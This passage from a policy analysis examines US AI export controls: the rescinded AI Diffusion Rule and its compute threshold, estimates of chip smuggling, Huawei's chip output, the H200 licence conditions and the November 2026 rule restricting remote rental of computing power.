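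The middle group included close allies, among them 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The other ten were on the favoured list, although goods move freely between all EU countries. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips without limits and presented no security risk, according to ABC News. BIS held that exports to any country, even an ally with good controls, carried some risk of theft or diversion, and that Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. A government could double its country's allocation by giving security assurances, but that did not explain why Portugal should have to give them when Spain did not.

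Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The objections had little to do with models. The chip limits would have immediately reduced companies' sales and offended governments, while the control on weights affected only a few developers, who rarely hand over their weights anyway. The control on weights was dropped largely because it was in the same rule as the chip limits.

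### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Trump administration had adopted most of the critics' arguments. According to Jenner & Block, BIS had earlier called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) adds that BIS cited diplomatic tension with partners it had relegated to "second-tier" status.

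The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, because an agency cannot remove a regulation by press release. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. GAO decided in May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing to review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the regulation did count as a rule. BIS had never submitted that instruction to Congress, but GAO's decision did not restart enforcement.

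The government struggled to write the simpler replacement. A draft that reached other agencies in February 2026 would have sped up approval for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It would also have required the owners of foreign clusters with 200,000 or more chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. The government withdrew the draft within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS then planned to complete the rescission by the end of the fiscal year in September, but it missed that date too. It deleted the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on rented computing power. By then the rule had been in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS had openly declined to enforce it for the last 18.

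### Could a threshold in training operations have lasted?

Developers decide how many operations to use before they start training, so a threshold based on that number tells them early whether they will need a licence. Tests of what a model can do come only after training, and people argue about the results. A count of operations is also a single number that an engineer can calculate and a lawyer can check.

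One problem with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations is that it would soon have covered many ordinary models. BIS noted that developers were increasing the computing power behind their largest models several times over each year. Under BIS's own limits, an authorised company in a middle-tier country could have had about 317,000 H100s in 2027, enough to complete a run of that size in a little over nine days, and BIS expected that company to be a year behind the leaders.

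Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the computing power needed halves every 8.4 months, as the CNAS report estimates, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 could be matched with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. BIS would then no longer have controlled the abilities that had worried it. Models have also gained ability by computing for longer before they answer, which does not count as training.

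The floating exclusion dealt with the first problem fairly well. Each time somebody published a stronger open model, the closed models it had overtaken would no longer be controlled, leaving controls only on those worth protecting. But BIS or the developers would have had to estimate how many operations it takes to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. The best open models now include Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, whose developer has no duty to help BIS with the estimate. A Chinese company could also have loosened the US control by releasing a stronger open model.

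The exclusion made the second problem worse, because BIS specified that the number should not fall as methods improved. Suppose matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations by published methods, and an American developer had secret methods twice as efficient. The developer could use 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model well ahead of anything published, and export the weights freely because its count was below 3 × 10²⁶. BIS gave developers' proprietary methods as one reason closed models were ahead.

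BIS could have revised the threshold, as it has revised its limits on chips, and it said it would consider better measures of ability as they appeared. With yearly revisions, the 10²⁶ threshold might have remained useful as a first filter for deciding which developers had to talk to BIS, but it could not have remained the only test of which models were dangerous. When BIS next restricted access to AI models, in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, it identified them by name.

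## Gaps in chip controls: smuggling, Chinese-made chips and more efficient training

With the AI Diffusion Rule gone, the United States relies almost entirely on chip controls to slow Chinese AI. A Chinese developer that can neither rent restricted chips abroad nor buy them under licence can still get round those controls by buying smuggled chips, using chips made in China, or adopting methods that need fewer chips.

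### Smuggling

Smuggled chips usually start out as ordinary exports. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers, tells the seller it will use them itself, and sends them on to China. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment in the largest known case, against three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. One of them was the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the three steered about $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Liaw and an alleged accomplice used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels from servers and put the labels on fake ones, so that US inspectors would think the chips were still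 in Southeast Asia.

Later that month, US authorities arrested three more people over orders for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The Trump administration says it has charged 17 people in six such investigations (Hindustan Times, *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). Fortune (2026) puts penalties and forfeitures over 12 months at nearly $420 million, but $252 million of that was a single penalty on Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment.

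Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways, counting in H100-equivalents (the arithmetic power of one Nvidia H100). The first estimate starts with known allegations of diversion, which total about 282,000. It subtracts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales up on the guess that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by what each probably sells in a year, which gives about 700,000. Reporters can count the sellers because they advertise, as reselling these chips isn't illegal there.

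Combining the two, Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate depends heavily on a guess about the share of diversions that are detected, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Two cases, involving Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the alleged diversions.

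Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its grey-market method from CNAS. ChinaTalk also raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro case became public.

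Public records confirm only a tiny part of this. C4ADS (2026), an illicit-trade research group, found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese university purchases and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips is about nine times the 32,000 H100s needed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in three months. But the chips are spread among many buyers, and Nvidia won't service them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how many work in large clusters.

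Controls on models can make smuggled chips less useful, because a developer gets more out of the chips if it can also steal American weights or train on an American model's answers (distillation). The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) treats smuggling and distillation as parts of the same Chinese effort. But model controls would not stop anyone from training on smuggled chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have brought the weights of a large closed model trained on such chips under US law, but a company that had knowingly bought them was unlikely to apply for a licence.

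### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed runs data centres in Southeast Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI includes the possibility that none did in its model. Some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may also have ties to China, according to C4ADS.

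The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the two departments published this account in November 2026, after Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings.

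US authorities have not disclosed any charges against Megaspeed (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*), and the company says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases (HeadTopics, *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*). The police warned her for playing down her role in the company and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

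The licensing rules created much of the opportunity for smuggling. Until November 2026, a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could usually import advanced chips into Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, so BIS had no application to review. A rule that month added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS can now ask questions before the chips are shipped, but buyers who are willing to lie to exporters may also lie to BIS.

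### Chips made in China

Opponents of chip controls often point out that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, attribute the figure to IDC, a market-research firm. It fits other estimates reasonably well. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips for all of 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and Epoch AI, in a separate report on Huawei, expects 1.5 million for 2026.

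Chip counts are a poor measure of total computing power. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. That would give Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's output of computing power. At the same average power per chip, the 572,000 chips are equivalent to about 336,000 H100s, roughly what Nvidia produces in five days.

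Memory is the main bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips this year have a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China. That figure may be too high, because Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

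Even so, Chinese companies have trained large models on Chinese chips. The best-documented is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was possible. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token. With 35 trillion tokens of training data, the formula given earlier for counting operations yields:

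6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a tenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 older Huawei chips, and conclude that Meituan's account is feasible. They also note that the model performs worse than the leading models.

The evidence for other models varies. *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) gives two more examples, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* cites a Reuters report about another.

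| Model | Developer | Chips | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | More than 50,000, probably Huawei's | Meituan; outside analysts found it feasible |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | About 6,000 Huawei Ascends | Huawei's technical papers |
| ERNIE 5.1 (one version) | Baidu | Baidu's own Kunlunxin P800s | Press reports |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Huawei Ascends | Reuters |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Huawei Ascends for part of the training | Reuters; the stage of training is unclear |

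According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. They calculate that the final training run of a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's best new chips, compared with about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The final run may also be a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a new model, because developers first have to test designs and data on smaller models.

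Huawei's chips are much more competitive at running models than at training them. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, it takes about three to five Huawei chips to match one Nvidia GB300 in running a model, and eight to ten in training one. Running a model depends more on memory speed, while training depends more on arithmetic speed, where Huawei is further behind.

Improvements in Chinese chips strengthen the case for protecting model weights. US rules on weights would not cover a model trained on Chinese chips, but a stolen American model becomes more valuable to China as those chips get better at running models, because the thief can skip training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Two of Huawei's main chips each have 128 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of either could hold a model the size of Kimi K3.

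### Did the controls help Huawei?

Todd Tiahrt, a former member of Congress, argues in Townhall that export controls helped Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had to buy Chinese ones, and Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later. Tiahrt compares this with the satellite rules that Congress passed in 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to advertise satellites without American parts. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform those rules. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) adds that new suppliers tend to stay in business after restrictions end.

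The market figures support part of this argument. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. Chinese developers that have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually improve the chips faster than their specifications suggest.

But the Chinese government has its own policy of replacing American chips. When the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, Beijing restricted its import. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Huawei would probably have gained customers even if Washington had sold more freely, though perhaps not as quickly. The scale of smuggling also suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good substitutes, as some China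 experts told Axios after the Super Micro indictment (*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026).

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many chips it can make for them and how good those chips are. The Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the Taiwanese factories that supply Nvidia, and Epoch AI attributes this largely to controls on equipment. So far, the limits on supply have affected China's total computing power more than the added demand for Huawei's chips has. If Chinese manufacturers solve their memory and equipment problems, Huawei will have benefited greatly from having guaranteed customers.

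### More efficient training

Chatham House considers efficiency a more important long-term weakness of chip controls than smuggling, because developers can now improve models without more computing power. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used better memory management and training data generated by other models to release a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals.

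One of the main techniques, mixture of experts, divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. LongCat-2.0, for example, uses 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights at a time. If it used them all, training would take about 33 times as many operations. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its weights would probably be more capable. Developers also store weights as shorter numbers, which need less memory and less work per calculation. A third technique, sparse attention, lets a model refer back to selected parts of a long document instead of all of it. Z.ai's version cuts the computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 on the longest texts its GLM-5.2 model accepts.

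Better methods multiply the value of whatever chips a developer has:

effective computing power = operations performed × efficiency of the methods

Suppose an American developer has enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations and a Chinese developer has enough for 10²⁵. If both make training more efficient at the rate that the 2024 CNAS report estimated, the Chinese developer will be able to match the American developer's original run in about 28 months. By then, the American developer will be able to do with 10²⁶ operations what used to take 10²⁷, so it will still have a tenfold lead.

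More efficient training therefore defeats a chip control meant to keep China's AI below a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help with a biological weapon, but not one meant to keep the United States ahead. Epoch AI similarly argues that methods needing less memory bandwidth would ease Nvidia's shortage as well as Huawei's.

The tenfold lead lasts only if both sides have equally good methods. A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to use them efficiently, but several of these developers publish their models, and American companies can copy the designs. American developers mostly keep their methods secret and have more chips for the experiments that lead to better ones. On balance this probably favours the United States. The lead could still become less valuable if extra computing power stopped adding much ability, because having fewer chips would then be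 only a small disadvantage.

Controls on model weights protect the lead that chips provide, although they can't stop training from becoming more efficient. An American developer can use a tenfold advantage in computing power to train a better model, but China shares the benefit if it obtains the weights. When an ability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, controls on American models delay China's access only until a Chinese developer can train an equivalent model with the chips it has.

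### Three bills in the defence package

Congress is close to tightening the chip controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed its version in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version contains three export-control bills, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg describes what they would do after late changes:

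- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China and other countries of concern of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one above the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
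- The MATCH Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over stricter limits on selling chipmaking tools to China, and then direct the administration to apply US controls to foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted tools already in China. They would now need US permission.

The Chip Security Act deals most directly with smuggling, because a fake server with a real label might fool an inspector but could not respond to a location check. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's software, which can track where chips are.

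The MATCH Act targets Chinese chip production. It would probably do more to limit Huawei than further restrictions on Nvidia's sales, because such restrictions increase demand for Huawei's chips. None of the three bills would bring back a control on model weights, and none can do much about more efficient training.

US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought about $2bn of Nvidia's chips, helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

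On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to include the bills in the final package. Negotiators had not released the package's text by 4 December, and both chambers still have to pass it. President Trump has not endorsed the three bills, although the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

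## Rented computing, and chip licences with conditions on models

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's best chips could rent them, apparently lawfully, in someone else's data centre abroad instead of smuggling them. BIS then restricted such rentals, ten months after it opened a licensed route for selling some advanced chips to China. In both cases, permission depends partly on what companies do with the chips, including which models they train and who receives them.

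### Renting what China could not buy

In October 2023 BIS barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS had not said whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold only their computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had long advised that supplying computing power was not an export, which suggested that such data centres were not covered. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest.

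BIS has given no figure for how much computing power China rents. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s (range 680,000 to 1.46 million) by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 (660,000) and more than Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 (880,000). The estimates are too rough to rank the three sources with confidence, but renting is clearly a major one. Rented chips are easier to use than smuggled ones because they are already in working clusters that somebody else maintains.

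A customer who trains a model on rented chips can download the weights when training ends. From May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing its control on weights, a Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia, train a model on them and transfer the weights to China without applying for a US licence.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to change the law. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access". The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued in the House debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be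 able to rent it either", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the companion bill in the Senate, which has not become law. The bill's definition covers any controlled "item", so the Commerce Department might also be able to apply it to foreigners who use American software, and perhaps American AI models, on a distant server.

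### From the H20 to the H200

While Congress debated rentals, the Trump administration changed its policy on sales twice. On 9 April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall within the existing limits. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. In July the administration reversed the decision and sales resumed. Mondaq notes that Nvidia's securities filing is the only public record of the first decision and that no public document records the second.

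On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the much stronger H200 and AMD's MI325X could also go to China, in return for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January, moving applications for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and the MI325X only just qualifies at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is 36,000.

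The new path covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia that wants to buy the same H200s still faces a presumption of denial.

BIS's Jeffrey Kessler said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He was treating Chinese demand as worth keeping, as the critics of chip controls in the previous section do. But David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By then, Beijing had spent months steering its companies away from Nvidia.

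### What the seller of an H200 has to certify

An exporter must certify nine things to get case-by-case review. Several of these certifications protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips meant for US users. It must also show that the total computing power of a given chip sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold, say, a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, enough for about 15 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The cap preserves an American lead in each product but sets no fixed limit on China's computing power.

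Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China, because an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment on US soil before it goes on.

For the remaining certifications, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work and describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers. It must also list every intended remote user that is in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or has a parent company there. BIS thus made chip sales conditional on information about rented computing ten months before it restricted rentals directly.

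If the buyer is a cloud operator, the exporter must also verify two commitments about models. First, the operator and its customers will not transfer weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Second, they will not give military users, organisations on the Entity List or other barred parties remote access to "any algorithm trained" on the chips.

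Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou buys 5,000 H200s under such a licence and names a local start-up as a customer. The start-up trains a model and wants to give a copy to a carmaker not named in the application. BIS's wording is awkward, but the most natural reading is that the start-up needs permission to do this. The start-up must not let an army research institute use the model, even through an API that doesn't reveal the weights.

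These commitments go further than the AI Diffusion Rule did in covering any model trained on the chips, whatever its size, so they cannot become outdated as a threshold in training operations can. They are much weaker in other respects. A Chinese developer that buys H200s only for its own use makes no promise about weights. The American exporter has to rely largely on what the Chinese operator tells it. BIS can check the certifications by any method it chooses, but its main sanction, as under the AI Diffusion Rule, is to refuse the operator more chips, which matters less if China is rejecting them.

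BIS kept the case-by-case path in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS deleted the general control on model weights in the same document, which left the conditions on H200 sales as the closest thing to a published export restriction on them.

### The rule on rented computing

NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the administration had resisted new limits on foreign access to American AI technology. That changed in the week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the new rule on remote access to that controversy. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026 and,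 unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided.

A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed that threshold. National Law Review gives the equivalents for other chips.

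| Chip | TPP of one chip | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low threshold for training. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and about a year to train a model like Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The threshold restricts running a finished model less. The same chips could hold 47 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each. At the speed of the user's test described earlier, those copies would serve about 60,000 people, each using 10,000 tokens a day.

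**Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive at one site or across linked sites, which share work over a network as a single pool. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Unlinked data centres, though, seem to count separately. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. If it connected the sites to train one large model, they would probably count as linked, but it could run a finished model at each site independently.

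**Customers and their owners.** BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The ownership checks are meant to catch Chinese companies that rent computing through a foreign spin-off. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

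BIS exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This lets Chinese shopping and social media companies keep much of their ordinary business abroad. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, so whether a chip shipment needs a licence can depend on what kind of model a tenant will run.

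The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. American-owned recipients are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports that name the parties and list the chips. According to Legal 500, exports to about 45 countries now need a licence. The rules are looser for the United Arab Emirates, another large buyer. Most shipments there have a presumption of approval, and transactions among pre-approved companies need no licence.

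**Changes of use.** A data centre that bought its chips lawfully may later need a licence if it starts renting too many of them to Chinese customers, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer. Centres that were already supplying "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or face restrictions on future exports.

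National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from American data centres, because the chips have not left the country. The Remote Access Security Act could cover it, since its coverage depends on where the user is.

### Two readings of "for an entity"

BIS used the words "for an entity" to extend its controls in two ways, one of which applies to past transactions. In the preamble to the November rule, it maintained that the 2023 restriction had always required a licence for more than chips sent to a Chinese company. Exporters also needed one, it said, if a Chinese company was the buyer behind the transaction or the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight.

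Nvidia seems to have had a similar idea. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators earlier that month that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This limit is far looser than the new threshold. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, but those chips would provide more than six times the 12 million TPP threshold.

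For the new data centre control, BIS also counts computing power as "for" a Chinese company when a non-Chinese customer uses it to train models for that company, to help train them, or to provide models to the company. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could hire a Singaporean contractor to rent the chips, train the model and send over the weights.

The last phrase covers much more than contractors. Suppose a South Korean company with no Chinese owners rents 5,000 H100s in Thailand, trains a model for its own purposes and later licenses it to a Chinese phone maker. The data centre's next shipment of chips could then need a licence. It is hard to see how a Taiwanese server manufacturer supplying the data centre would find out about the phone maker.

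### One data centre, step by step

Consider an invented, Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. It bought 3,000 H100s without a licence in 2025 and now wants 1,000 more. It rents out its chips as follows:

- 600 to a Chinese online retailer, which uses them to choose the products each shopper sees.
- 500 to an AI company from Shenzhen, which is training a chatbot.
- 400 to a Singaporean start-up, which is training a model for a bank in Shanghai.
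- 1,500 to Malaysian and Japanese customers with no Chinese business.

The seller needs a licence for the 1,000 new chips whoever the tenants are, because the chips are going to a Malaysian company in Malaysia. It then has to ask about the tenants. The Shenzhen company's 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The Singaporean start-up has no Chinese owners, but it is training a model for a Chinese bank, so its 400 chips count too. The 900 chips total 14.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so the data centre control applies.

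The retailer's 600 chips are harder to classify. Holland & Knight describe the exemption as covering the computing power used for recommendations, which would exclude those chips from the count. WilmerHale describe it as applying when a data centre provides computing power only for recommendations. This one does not, so on that reading the total is 23.7 million TPP. If the start-up left, the choice of reading would decide the matter, since the count would be 7.9 million on Holland & Knight's and 17.4 million on WilmerHale's. If the retailer began using the same chips to write product descriptions, it would lose the exemption on either reading.

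No single Chinese company uses more than half of the centre, so the older restriction does not apply and the operator has nothing to report for past years. It must still get a licence by 17 February to keep all its current tenants. BIS will review the application case by case but has not explained which factors it will consider, or what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no decision by that date. The operator could instead end one of the contracts. If its parent company were Texan, it would not need the Malaysian licence but would still need the data centre licence.

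Suppose the operator gives the Shenzhen company notice in January, when the chatbot is already finished. The company downloads the weights and runs them on Huawei chips in China. It needs no American licence to do so, and neither the operator nor the seller has to report where the weights went.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

Opponents of the rule draw their best argument from the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale notes that BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Congress did not enact the bill, but BIS issued the rule anyway.

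The government replies that it is still regulating chips. The rule describes the measure as "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. The Commerce Department presents the measure as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical access, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

The reply is convincing for new shipments. BIS has often required a licence for an ordinary export because of what the buyer would do with the goods, and shipping a chip to a data centre in Johor is an export. The case is less clear when a data centre that already has its chips takes on its first Chinese customers, but the use of the chips has at least changed.

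BIS's legal case is weakest for existing rentals. If a data centre has served the same Chinese customer since 2024, nobody is shipping anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in such a case. The claim about 2023 is also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and National Law Review mocks it as BIS discovering a rule that had supposedly existed all along.

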